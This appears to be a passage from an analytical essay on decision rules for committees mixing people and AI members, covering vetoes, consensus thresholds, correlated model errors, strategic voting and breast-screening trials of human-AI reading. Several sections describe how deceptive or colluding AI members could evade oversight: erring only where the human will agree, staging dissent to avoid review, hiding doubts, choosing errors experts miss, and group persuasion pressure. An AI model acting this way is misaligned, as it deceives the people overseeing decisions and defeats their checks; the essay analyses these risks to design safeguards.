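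An AI system that always votes yes is a simpler danger. Berger and colleagues point out that a motion then passes unless two people vote against it. If each person spots 60% of bad motions, 64% of the bad ones pass, compared with 40% if one person decided alone.

### Why agreement is the weak point

When the first person makes the same mistake as the AI system, the two agree and nobody else looks at the case. In 100 cases where the AI system is wrong, the first person also gets 20 wrong, and those decisions are final. The other 80 go to the tie-breaker, who gets 16 wrong. More than half of the 36 errors therefore never reach the tie-breaker.

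An AI system that could predict the first person's mistakes would do even more damage. It could give the wrong answer only in the 20% of cases where that person was about to make the same mistake, and the right answer otherwise. The two would then agree every time, and the tie-breaker would never vote. The organisation might take this agreement as a sign that the procedure was working well.

Using several AI systems doesn't remove this weakness. If four AI systems vote among themselves and their majority counts as one answer, one person's agreement with that answer still settles the case. The AI bloc in the committee of six also needs only one person's agreement.

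The organisation could have a second person check the agreed cases as well, and call in a third if the second person disagrees. The table compares this with the other arrangements, assuming people are right 80% of the time and everyone judges independently.

| Arrangement | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is always wrong | People per case if the AI is right 90% of the time |
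|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 92.8% | 64% | 1.26 |
| Tree with agreed cases checked | 91.2% | 76.8% | 2.16 |
| Majority of three people, no AI | 89.6% | 89.6% | 2.32 |

The extra check lowers accuracy by 1.6 percentage points when the AI system is good and raises it by 12.8 points when the system is always wrong. It also uses up most of the time that people would otherwise save.

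Checking a random sample of agreed cases would take less work, but it probably wouldn't reveal an AI system that chose its errors carefully. Suppose the AI system deliberately gives the wrong answer in 100 of 10,000 cases, and a second person checks a tenth of the cases in which it agreed with the first person. The sample would include only about two of the AI system's errors. The second person would probably dispute both, but would also wrongly dispute about 158 correct answers. It would make more sense to check every agreed case in which an error would be especially harmful, such as the largest grants.

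## Requiring consensus or a supermajority

An organisation can require more members to agree before a motion passes, instead of giving one person extra power. Sah and Stiglitz called the two extremes a hierarchy, in which every member must approve a project, and a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough.

If a motion needs approval from all five independent members of a hierarchy, and each passes 25% of bad motions, only about 0.1% of bad motions get through (0.25⁵ ≈ 0.00098). But requiring everyone's approval also lets any member block a good motion by mistake. If seven independent members each refuse 10% of good motions, about 52% of good motions fail.

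This table gives both error rates for a committee of seven independent members who each vote for 25% of bad motions and against 10% of good ones.

| Yes votes needed | Bad motions that pass | Good motions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.13% | 15.0% |
| 7 | 0.006% | 52.2% |

Each additional vote required blocks fewer bad motions and more good ones than the last. Going from four votes to five blocks another 5.8% of bad motions and 2.3% of good ones, while going from six to seven blocks another 0.13% of bad motions and 37% of good ones. If good and bad motions are equally common, requiring six votes instead of five makes sense only if passing a bad motion does at least about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. For requiring seven instead of six, the figure is about 290 times.

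### When members make the same mistakes

These figures depend on independence. Li and Hai replace it with a model in which each member forms a score for the motion. Part of the score is the same for everyone, like the effect of a misleading paragraph in the file, and the rest is the member's own:

Score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

Both parts are random draws from a standard bell curve. A member votes yes if the score falls below a cut-off, set so that each member approves the right share of motions overall. The number ρ is the correlation between members' scores. At 0 the members judge independently, and close to 1 they nearly always vote alike.

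As the committee grows, the members' own parts cancel out in the majority vote but the shared part stays. If each member is right with probability p, the error rate of a very large majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below x. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is Φ(−0.84 / 0.77), or about 14%. A single member is wrong 20% of the time, so adding any number of colleagues removes less than a third of the errors. With independent members the error rate would fall to zero.

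Correlation also weakens consensus rules. The next table applies the model to the committee of seven when all seven must agree.

| Correlation between members | Bad motions that pass | Good motions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 3.8% | 31% |
| 1 | 25% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.6, about 600 times as many bad motions pass as under independence. Fewer good motions fail, because members' mistaken refusals also fall on the same cases. At a correlation of 1, the committee has the same error rates as a single member, whatever threshold it uses.

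### How alike the errors of AI models are

Li and Hai estimated these correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 models, which ranged from small open models to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models had to approve or reject items in four tasks, judging whether evidence supports a claim, a maths solution is correct, a program works, or an answer is true rather than a common misconception. Each model voted on every item four times, three of them with some randomness in its output.

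When the same model voted repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00 and the average was 0.84. Taking the majority of three such votes hardly improved the result. Four copies of one model therefore provide little more than one independent judgment, even if their outputs vary.

Open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 0.24 to 0.85. If members are right 80% of the time, correlations in that range would make a very large majority wrong in 4% to 18% of cases.

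Choosing models from different families didn't clearly help. On bad items, the raw correlation was lower within families (0.48) than between them (0.60), and Li and Hai found no clear difference after adjusting for the models' ability and the task. An organisation that wants members with different blind spots has to test the models on the kind of cases it handles, since knowing who developed them is little help.

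Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the estimated correlation on bad items for weaker open models in all four tasks, though the change in maths could have been due to chance. The eight strongest models had no clear reduction. Their correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.84 in fact-checking and from 0.78 to 0.76 in spotting misconceptions, but these figures are rough because only a few pairs of these models made enough errors to measure.

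Adding members helped only modestly. In three of the tasks, loss, which combines the two kinds of error, was 11% to 21% lower for committees of 25 than for committees of three. In maths the larger committees did slightly worse, probably because many of the models were barely better than chance.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

To decide how many yes votes to require, Li and Hai weigh the two kinds of error with a single number:

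κ = (chance that a motion is bad × harm of passing it) / (chance that it is good × harm of refusing it)

The loss from a rule is then the share of good motions it refuses plus κ times the share of bad motions it passes. An organisation with a record of past cases and their outcomes can calculate this loss for every threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest loss.

Li and Hai tested the method by setting thresholds on half of the items and measuring losses on the other half, with values of κ from 0.25 to 4. Simple majority had a loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by cost reduced the loss to 52.50 when errors were assumed to be independent, and to 50.77 when correlations were taken into account, which is 15.7% lower than simple majority.

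More than four fifths of the gain therefore came from considering which mistake was worse. The correlations mattered less, although they changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. For committees of repeated votes from one model, the total gain was only 2%, because all thresholds give much the same result when members vote alike. The tests used benchmark items with clear answers, whereas a funding committee may have to wait years to learn which of its decisions were wrong.

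### Whose agreement the rule requires

Under full consensus, every AI member has a veto. In a committee of seven, one faulty model that always votes no blocks every decision, even if the other six members agree. An organisation that adopts consensus to restrain its AI members also lets any of them block a decision that all the human members support.

It could instead require only the people to agree, or require separate majorities of the people and the AI members. The table below compares the rules for three people and four AI members. Each person again independently passes 25% of bad motions and refuses 10% of good ones. In the first two columns of figures, the AI members are honest and have the same error rates as the people, but all four always vote together. In the other columns, they cast the same vote on every motion, whether it is good or bad.

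| Rule | Bad pass, AI honest | Good fail, AI honest | Bad pass, AI always votes yes | Good fail, AI always votes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 25% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Five of seven | 14.5% | 10.1% | 57.8% | 100% |
| Six of seven | 3.9% | 12.5% | 15.6% | 100% |
| All seven | 0.4% | 34.4% | 1.6% | 100% |
| All three people | 1.6% | 27.1% | 1.6% | 27.1% |
| Separate majorities | 3.9% | 12.5% | 15.6% | 100% |

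A consensus of the people is the only rule here that can still pass motions when the AI members reject everything. In the table, the three people's agreement is enough to pass a motion, so the AI members' votes are advisory. If the charter also requires four yes votes in total, the AI bloc can again block every motion. A charter that says only "the people must agree" doesn't specify whether their agreement is enough.

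When the AI members are honest, requiring separate majorities rejects far fewer good motions than requiring full consensus. If good and bad motions are equally common, full consensus is better only if passing a bad motion is more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Under separate majorities, one faulty AI member cannot block a motion alone, since three of the four AI votes are enough, but any two AI members can block it together.

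When the AI members all vote the same way, separate majorities and a threshold of six give the same result, because both require yes votes from all the AI members and at least two people. The rules can differ when the AI members split. If one person and one AI member vote no, the motion has five yes votes, so it passes under separate majorities but fails under the threshold of six.

The possible rules for a committee of one person and one AI system are to require a yes from both or to accept a yes from either. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* calls the first rule "diagnostic skepticism" and the second "diagnostic alertness". Skepticism may beat relying on one judge when the condition they are looking for is rare, and alertness may do so when it is common.

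Suppose a person and an AI system are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, and only 10% of motions are good. Requiring both to say yes gives the right answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 67.2% if either yes is enough. If 90% of motions are good, the two figures swap. If half are good, both rules are right 80% of the time, so the second judge changes which mistakes the pair makes but not its overall accuracy. If the person and the AI system always make the same mistakes, the second judge makes no difference in any of these cases.

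### Wrongful blocking and deadlock

Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested majority and unanimity rules with a language model playing three representatives, each instructed to get the best result for its own group. One representative chose the final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, with two versions of the discussion, so each rule produced 24 offers. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and every one left a group worse off than the fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. Unanimity prevented the harmful deals, but the representatives missed a compromise in 22 of 24 cases, even though every game contained one that would have helped all three groups.

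The problem was what the proposer put to the vote, not how the representatives voted. In a later experiment under unanimity, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, all 37 offers that benefited everyone passed, and the losing side rejected all 83 that would have harmed it. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second representative vetoed, so everyone got the fallback.

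The voting record for that game would show the second representative blocking a deal, but not the better plan it had asked for. In all 60 games, the representative who stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but only 6 games ended in such an agreement. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the figure rose to 31. A vote on the requested plan would have offered everyone a gain in every game. A mixed committee with a consensus rule could therefore let any member who blocks a motion put an alternative to the vote.

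Each of Ali's games had known payoffs and a single offer, and the same model played all three roles. When members aren't sure of the facts, they may also block a proposal that would have helped them. O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, simulated organisations that share a rule for screening components and hold private test records showing where the rule is wrong. The organisations voted on corrections to the rule, and when the records contained errors, a mistaken organisation vetoed the right correction in 32 of 200 cases.

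Unanimity also let bad corrections through. One passed because a gap in a party's records hid the harm, and it broke as many cases as it fixed. Under a two-of-three majority, a correction that hurt one party passed with the votes of the two it didn't affect. Two parties that wanted opposite corrections could also alternate in winning votes, so the shared rule kept switching back and forth.

The vetoes also revealed information. One party made nine proposals, watched the votes, and estimated another's secret limit as 37, when it was 38. AI members that write proposals could estimate a veto holder's limit in the same way.

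O'Hare resolved the conflicts by letting a veto stand only if an independent test confirmed the objection. But the simulation used the true answers as the test, so the method was bound to work. The voting experiments also used invented data and no human voters, so the 16% rate of wrongful vetoes may not hold for real organisations.

Two further experiments suggest that AI agents have more trouble passing proposals than making them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents who shared a simulated resource proposed 2,171 laws and enacted 531. They often proposed excluding a member but almost never passed such a law, and the paper attributes the failures to the agents' inability to pass laws in time to save the resource. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) had six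 AI evaluators judge six technical proposals that all met the basic requirements. Two proposals passed under a rule that let some objections outweigh any amount of support, and three passed after the rule was revised once. The experiment was a single run, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure it.

Agents can fail to agree even when they have no conflicting preferences. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. The agents had no preference among the numbers and exchanged proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds. The game ended early if two thirds of them voted to stop.

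With no saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with all the agents agreeing on a valid number. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 only 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts. Of the two models tested, the larger, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Telling the larger model that malicious agents might be present, even though none were, reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding one real saboteur to eight honest agents made success collapse, again mainly by preventing agreement.

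Both models are small and from one family, and the large difference between them suggests that stronger models would do better. The experiment also tested open-ended agreement, which is harder than voting yes or no. If a committee votes once on a fixed motion and misses the threshold, the default outcome applies and the committee moves on. The kind of deadlock Berdoz and colleagues saw is more likely when AI members have to draft a text that everyone accepts.

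### Voting yes because everyone else has

The discussion so far has assumed that members vote according to their own judgment. In 1998 the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that a unanimity rule gives jurors a reason not to. According to Kattwinkel and Winter's *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2026), Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a large jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

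The argument starts from the fact that a no vote changes the result only if everyone else votes yes. Suppose seven members each judge a motion correctly 80% of the time, good and bad motions are equally common, and every member wants to pass any motion that is more likely good than bad. One member thinks the motion is bad. If the other six vote honestly and all say yes, the odds that it is good are 1,024 to 1, even after counting that member's doubts. The member should therefore vote yes, because the vote matters only in that situation.

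But if everyone reasons this way, a yes vote is no longer much evidence about the motion. The voting pattern is stable when members with doubts vote yes about 68% of the time. Then 12.5% of bad motions pass and 37% of good ones fail. If the same members voted honestly under simple majority rule, only 3.3% of bad motions would pass and 3.3% of good ones would fail. As members are added, the share of bad motions that pass under unanimity rises towards 16%.

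The size of the effect depends on how cautious the members are. If they want to be 90% sure before passing a motion, those with doubts vote yes about 35% of the time, and only 0.6% of bad motions pass, but 62% of good ones fail.

One reply is that a member's evidence in the example is never strong enough to outweigh six yes votes. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, show that a unanimity rule can still reach the right verdict in a very large jury if there is no limit to how strong a juror's evidence of innocence can be. A committee member who discovers that an applicant forged its accounts has good reason to object, however many colleagues have voted yes. Unanimity is riskier when every member has only weak evidence.

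Discussion also weakens the argument. If the seven members share the same aims and honestly tell each other what they found, they all know how many have doubts and they all want the same result, so nobody has to infer the others' doubts from the votes. But an AI member that wants the motion to pass could hide its doubts.

A third reply is to replace unanimity with majority rule and a separate power of veto. Kattwinkel and Winter cite work by Bouton and colleagues, who argue that this is better when members sometimes have private reasons to oppose one of the options. Under unanimity, a mild no stops the motion just as a firm objection does. With a separate veto, members can vote no to express a doubt without stopping the motion.

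It is uncertain how far this applies to a mixed committee. The people in Granic and Wagner's experiments voted less strategically than theory predicts, and an AI member instructed to report its own judgment may not vote strategically at all. But people may defer to a series of yes votes without calculating the odds. That deference is less reasonable when AI members vote alike, and a person who counts four copies of a model as four separate opinions will give up an objection too easily. In the example, if the four AI members always share one judgment, the odds after six yes votes and one doubt are 16 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1. If the AI members vote yes on everything, the odds are only 4 to 1.

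### Rules that reject too much agreement

Kattwinkel and Winter studied an organisation that needs more certainty than its committee members do. They proved that the best rule passes a motion only if the number of yes votes is neither too low nor too high. Under ancient Jewish law, for example, a court had to acquit a defendant in a death penalty case if the judges voted unanimously to convict.

Their example has nine members, who each see favourable evidence for two thirds of good motions and one third of bad ones. The members want to pass a motion if at least three of the nine have favourable evidence, but the organisation wants at least five. If the organisation requires five yes votes, a member with unfavourable evidence can change the result only when exactly four others vote yes. If those four are voting according to their evidence, there are enough favourable findings for the member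 to want the motion to pass, so the member votes yes too. The organisation could get all members to vote according to their evidence by requiring only three yes votes, but then 62% of bad motions would pass.

If the organisation also refuses any motion that gets all nine votes, a false yes becomes risky, because it defeats the motion when the other eight members have voted yes. As long as members aren't too eager to pass motions, this risk keeps them honest even when the minimum rises from three votes to four. A rule that passes motions with four to eight votes lets through 35% of bad motions, down from 62%, and 93% of good ones, down from 99%.

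When the organisation and its members agree on how much certainty they need, an ordinary threshold works best. Kattwinkel and Winter prove that when the organisation and its members disagree strongly enough, the best rule must either ignore the votes or reject the motion at some high vote counts. Their proof assumes that members' evidence is independent given whether the motion is good, an assumption that AI members sharing a model would violate.

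Li and Hai give another reason to distrust complete agreement that doesn't depend on strategy. Members' errors may be more strongly correlated on bad motions than on good ones. In an extreme case, nine members judge good motions independently, and each approves 75% of them. On bad motions they all vote alike and approve 25%. The members unanimously approve 7.5% of good motions but 25% of bad ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a unanimously approved motion is bad 77% of the time. A motion that gets exactly eight votes must be good, because the members never split on bad ones.

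With less extreme correlations, unanimity may still be evidence for a motion, but weaker evidence than a vote of eight to one. Whether this happens depends on the panel. Li and Hai found almost the same average correlations for good and bad items, although some pairs of models were clearly more correlated on bad items, especially when checking facts and spotting misconceptions. An organisation can look for the pattern in its own records by comparing how often unanimous and split decisions turned out badly.

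Refusing every unanimous motion would usually block too many good ones. In a committee of seven where each member independently approves 90% of good motions, 48% of good motions would be unanimous and therefore fail. A milder rule would send unanimous motions to an outside reviewer.

### Staged dissent

AI members that coordinate could get around either rule by having one of them vote no. Suppose the committee of three people and four AI members passes motions with four to six yes votes. If all four AI members vote yes, a motion fails only if all three people also vote yes. If one AI member votes no instead, the motion fails only if all three people vote no. An AI bloc that can predict the people's votes can therefore pass any motion it wants. Kattwinkel and Winter's proof doesn't cover this, because in their model each member decides alone.

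The rule also doesn't stop the bloc from passing a motion that all the people oppose, since it then gets only four votes. A rule aimed at the AI members would do more. If the committee sends a motion to review whenever all four AI members agree, the bloc has to give up one vote to avoid review, and then needs a person to vote with it. Many motions would go to review even without collusion, because AI members with correlated errors often agree.

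Requiring full consensus makes staged dissent impossible, because a single no vote defeats the motion. But every motion that passes is then unanimous, so people can no longer use the level of agreement to tell good motions from bad.

Staged no votes would also hide the dissent deficit that Sasahara and colleagues propose looking for, because the AI members would appear to disagree about as often as independent members do. However, the bloc can only stage dissent when it has votes to spare, and under simple majority it needs all four of its votes to pass a motion that all three people oppose. An auditor could therefore examine those motions separately. If all seven members judged independently, with the error rates in the first table and equal numbers of good and bad motions, the four AI members would unanimously support about 0.5% of the motions that all three people oppose. If the AI members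 were honest but always voted alike, they would support about 25%. A rate well above 0.5% is a reason to investigate.

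## How well people use the final say

A human veto, casting vote or override is only as good as the judgment of the person who uses it. The veto calculations assumed that each person spots 60% of bad motions, but the real figure could be much lower for someone who doesn't understand the proposals or has no time to read them.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. If a person holds a veto but approves whatever the AI members recommend, the person has formal authority and the AI members have real authority.

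In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look the same until someone investigates them. Some would do so much harm that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth, but may fail. If the boss finds out, they pick the project they like best. If only the subordinate finds out, the boss approves the subordinate's recommendation, because their interests overlap enough to make this better than doing nothing.

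For a mixed committee, let E be the probability that the person with the final say learns what the projects are worth, and e the probability that the AI members do. Let α be the probability that the AI members' favourite project is also the person's. The person then gets their favourite with probability

E + (1 − E)eα

and the AI members have real authority in a share (1 − E)e of decisions. If the person can judge 30% of decisions for themselves and the AI members are always informed, the AI members effectively make the other 70%. With α at 90%, the person still gets their favourite 93% of the time.

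This person has little reason to investigate more, because raising E from 30% to 40% would increase their success rate only from 93% to 94%. If α were 50%, the same effort would raise it from 65% to 70%. People therefore have the least reason to check the AI members they trust most. A person who believes that α is 90% when it is 50% expects to get their favourite 93% of the time but gets it only 65%. They may not discover the error, because they see little reason to make the checks that would reveal it.

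In the model, heavy checking by the boss also leads subordinates to investigate less, because they expect to be overruled. AI members might not do this if they are instructed to investigate everything. A veto holder also has less power than the model's boss, who can switch to a better project after investigating.

People outside the committee may hold some of the real authority. In *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, Sadowsky (2026) discusses a large financial institution that decided to let an internal AI system guide its shareholder votes. Sadowsky, a company director, argues that judgment then moves to the people who choose the training data, weight the variables and decide when someone may override the system.

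### People and AI systems reading the same scans

Breast screening provides some of the best field evidence on how people use the final say. AI systems read the same mammograms (breast X-rays) as radiologists, and people decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. The tests then show whether she has cancer.

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided by consensus whether to recall the woman. The AI system had no vote in that decision. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, compares what happened to flagged mammograms depending on which of the three had flagged them.

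| Who flagged the mammogram | Women discussed | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI system and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Two radiologists only | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

When radiologists discussed a flagged mammogram, they recalled the woman about a third as often if only the AI system had flagged it as if only one radiologist had. But the women recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled after a radiologist's flag. The radiologists seem to have demanded stronger evidence before acting on the AI system's flags.

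The radiologists may have been right to recall so few of these women. The 86 they chose may have been the obvious cases, and most of the other 1,800 may have been healthy. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers acknowledged the AI system may pick up signs that are harder for a radiologist to see, so the low recall rate need not reflect mistrust. The researchers planned to check how many of the women developed cancer before their next screening.

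Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took old mammograms from two London screening centres, for which later cancer diagnoses were already known, and replaced the second human reader with an AI system. Pairs of readers then settled the disagreements, and at one centre they also reviewed every case that both readers wanted to recall. In 93 cases, the AI system had correctly flagged a woman with cancer and the pair overruled it. Doctors had found 80 of these cancers after the original screening, 28 of them before the next screening and 52 at it.

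Some of these decisions were reasonable. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check the location, the AI system had marked the wrong place, so the readers were right to reject that evidence. The pairs also rejected many false alarms from both the AI system and the first human reader. For each woman with cancer they decided not to recall, they spared about 33 healthy women a recall.

The German PRAIM study tried a different procedure with 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either found it suspicious, they and a head radiologist decided together whether to recall the woman. For each case, the radiologists could choose whether to use an AI system, which labelled some mammograms "normal" before they read them. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the system had rated it highly suspicious, the system then showed an alert prompting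 the radiologist to reconsider.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists saw 2,233 alerts from an AI system and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it, at about the same recall rate. The study wasn't randomised, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the cases in which radiologists used the system and those in which they didn't.

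About 24% of PRAIM's alerts led to a recall, compared with 4.6% of the flags that only the AI system raised in ScreenTrustCAD. Asking one radiologist to reconsider may work better than bringing an AI system's flag to a meeting. But PRAIM's system marked only 1.5% of mammograms as highly suspicious, while ScreenTrustCAD's flagged 5.5%, so PRAIM's alerts may have been stronger.

In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial with 105,934 women, the AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists also saw the system's findings and made the final decision.

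*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the AI system and 73.8% with standard reading by two radiologists. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was 12% lower with the AI system, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

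These studies show how people work with a competent AI system that has no reason to mislead them. MASAI's rule would be riskier with a system that had such a reason, because the system could give a bad case a low score so that fewer people check it.

### Who overrides well

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who decided bail alone and could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

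These figures count judges, so they don't give the share of individual overrides that improved a decision. The study has some evidence that the good judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

An organisation could therefore gain a lot by choosing its veto holder based on their record, but that record is hard to assess. A court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, and Angelova, Dobbie and Yang had to develop statistical methods to deal with this. A funding committee has the same problem with projects it refused. If it looks only at the projects it funded, it will see the weak projects the veto holder let through but not the good ones they blocked.

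The judges erred by overriding an algorithm that was usually better than they were, but people can also err by following an AI system that is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

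The radiologists in that experiment saw the suggestion while forming their own opinion, whereas those in ScreenTrustCAD first read the mammograms without it. This may be why the first group deferred too much and the second perhaps too little.

How easily people can recognise an error matters too. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists were given the marks of a first reader, which was either an AI system or another radiologist. Across 1,760 readings, they corrected 20 of 52 missed cancers and 193 of 394 false alarms, but also changed 68 correct results to wrong ones.

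The odds that the experts corrected a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI system. But while they corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, they corrected only 21% of those about harmless masses. A deceptive AI member would presumably choose errors like the ones about masses, which look plausible to an expert.

### How persuasive AI systems are

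An AI member can also argue for its recommendation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

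The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI system and studied what it would have said in their place, the gap was still 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

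In this research, experts competed with AI systems to persuade members of the public, so it doesn't show how much an AI committee member could sway a professional who knows the proposal well. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

Much of the AI systems' advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54-word replies, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A committee could set similar limits on what its AI members send to the veto holder. The AI members would still be as persuasive as an elite debater, and the limits could also keep useful facts from the veto holder.

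Several AI members can also sway people more than one member making the same arguments. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, keeping the content of the conversation the same. People who talked to several agents felt more pressure to agree and moved further towards the agents' opinion.

Sasahara and colleagues cite research on panels of AI advisers in which a single dissenter made people conform less, while wider disagreement confused them. But AI systems acting together to pressure a person into agreeing can leave out the dissenter.

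### What agreement among AI members is worth

A veto holder who sees four AI members agree has to decide how much weight to give their agreement. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. On some motions, all four rely on one shared judgment, and on the rest they judge independently. The table shows how likely they are to be right when they all agree.

| Share of motions with one shared judgment | Odds that a unanimous recommendation is right | Probability | Equivalent number of independent members |
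|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 256 to 1 | 99.6% | 4 |
| 10% | 21 to 1 | 95% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 6 to 1 | 86% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% | 1 |

Even a little dependence between members removes most of the value of their agreement. If the four members share a judgment on only a tenth of motions, their unanimous recommendation is about as reliable as one from two independent members. Independent members are almost never all wrong together, so nearly all unanimous mistakes come from the shared judgments.

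A person who doesn't know how often the AI members rely on the same judgment should probably count their unanimous recommendation as one or two opinions. The committee could also combine the AI members' four statements into one, which would remove some of the social pressure without hiding any of the arguments.

Agreement between a person and an AI system can be stronger evidence than agreement between two people. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists found cancer in 61 of the 632 women (9.7%) whom the AI system and one radiologist had flagged, but in only 9 of the 629 (1.4%) whom two radiologists had flagged and the AI system had not. Part of the gap arises because the absence of an AI flag was itself evidence that the women in the second group were healthy. Still, in their discussions, the radiologists chose to recall more of the women whom two radiologists had flagged, so they gave more weight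 to the less reliable kind of agreement.

### Too many cases and too little time

Adding an AI reader can reduce routine work but give people more disagreements to settle. In the study by Warren and colleagues, replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human readings, but cases for arbitration rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitration cases rose by 142% at the centre that sent only disagreements to arbitration and by 22% at the one that already reviewed every recall.

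Adding an AI system as an extra reader, instead of replacing a human reader with it, creates more work with nothing to offset it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule as ScreenTrustCAD for 15,356 women in Germany. The AI system raised the number of cases for discussion from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of cancers found from 105 to 115. Radiologists therefore held about 86 extra discussions for each additional cancer.

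Reviewing extra cases flagged by AI needn't take long. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which an AI system sent 1,345 additional cases to senior readers. They read about 90% of these at least as fast as an ordinary mammogram, which takes around a minute, and found 11 cancers. But a person who has learned that nearly every alert is false may dismiss a correct one just as quickly.

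Whoever sets the AI system's threshold largely determines how many cases people have to review. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a research review, concludes that AI's effect on recalls seems to depend on this threshold and on how people settle disagreements, not on the algorithm. The right threshold can also change. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 12 British sites tried Google's system on current cases, which differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting.

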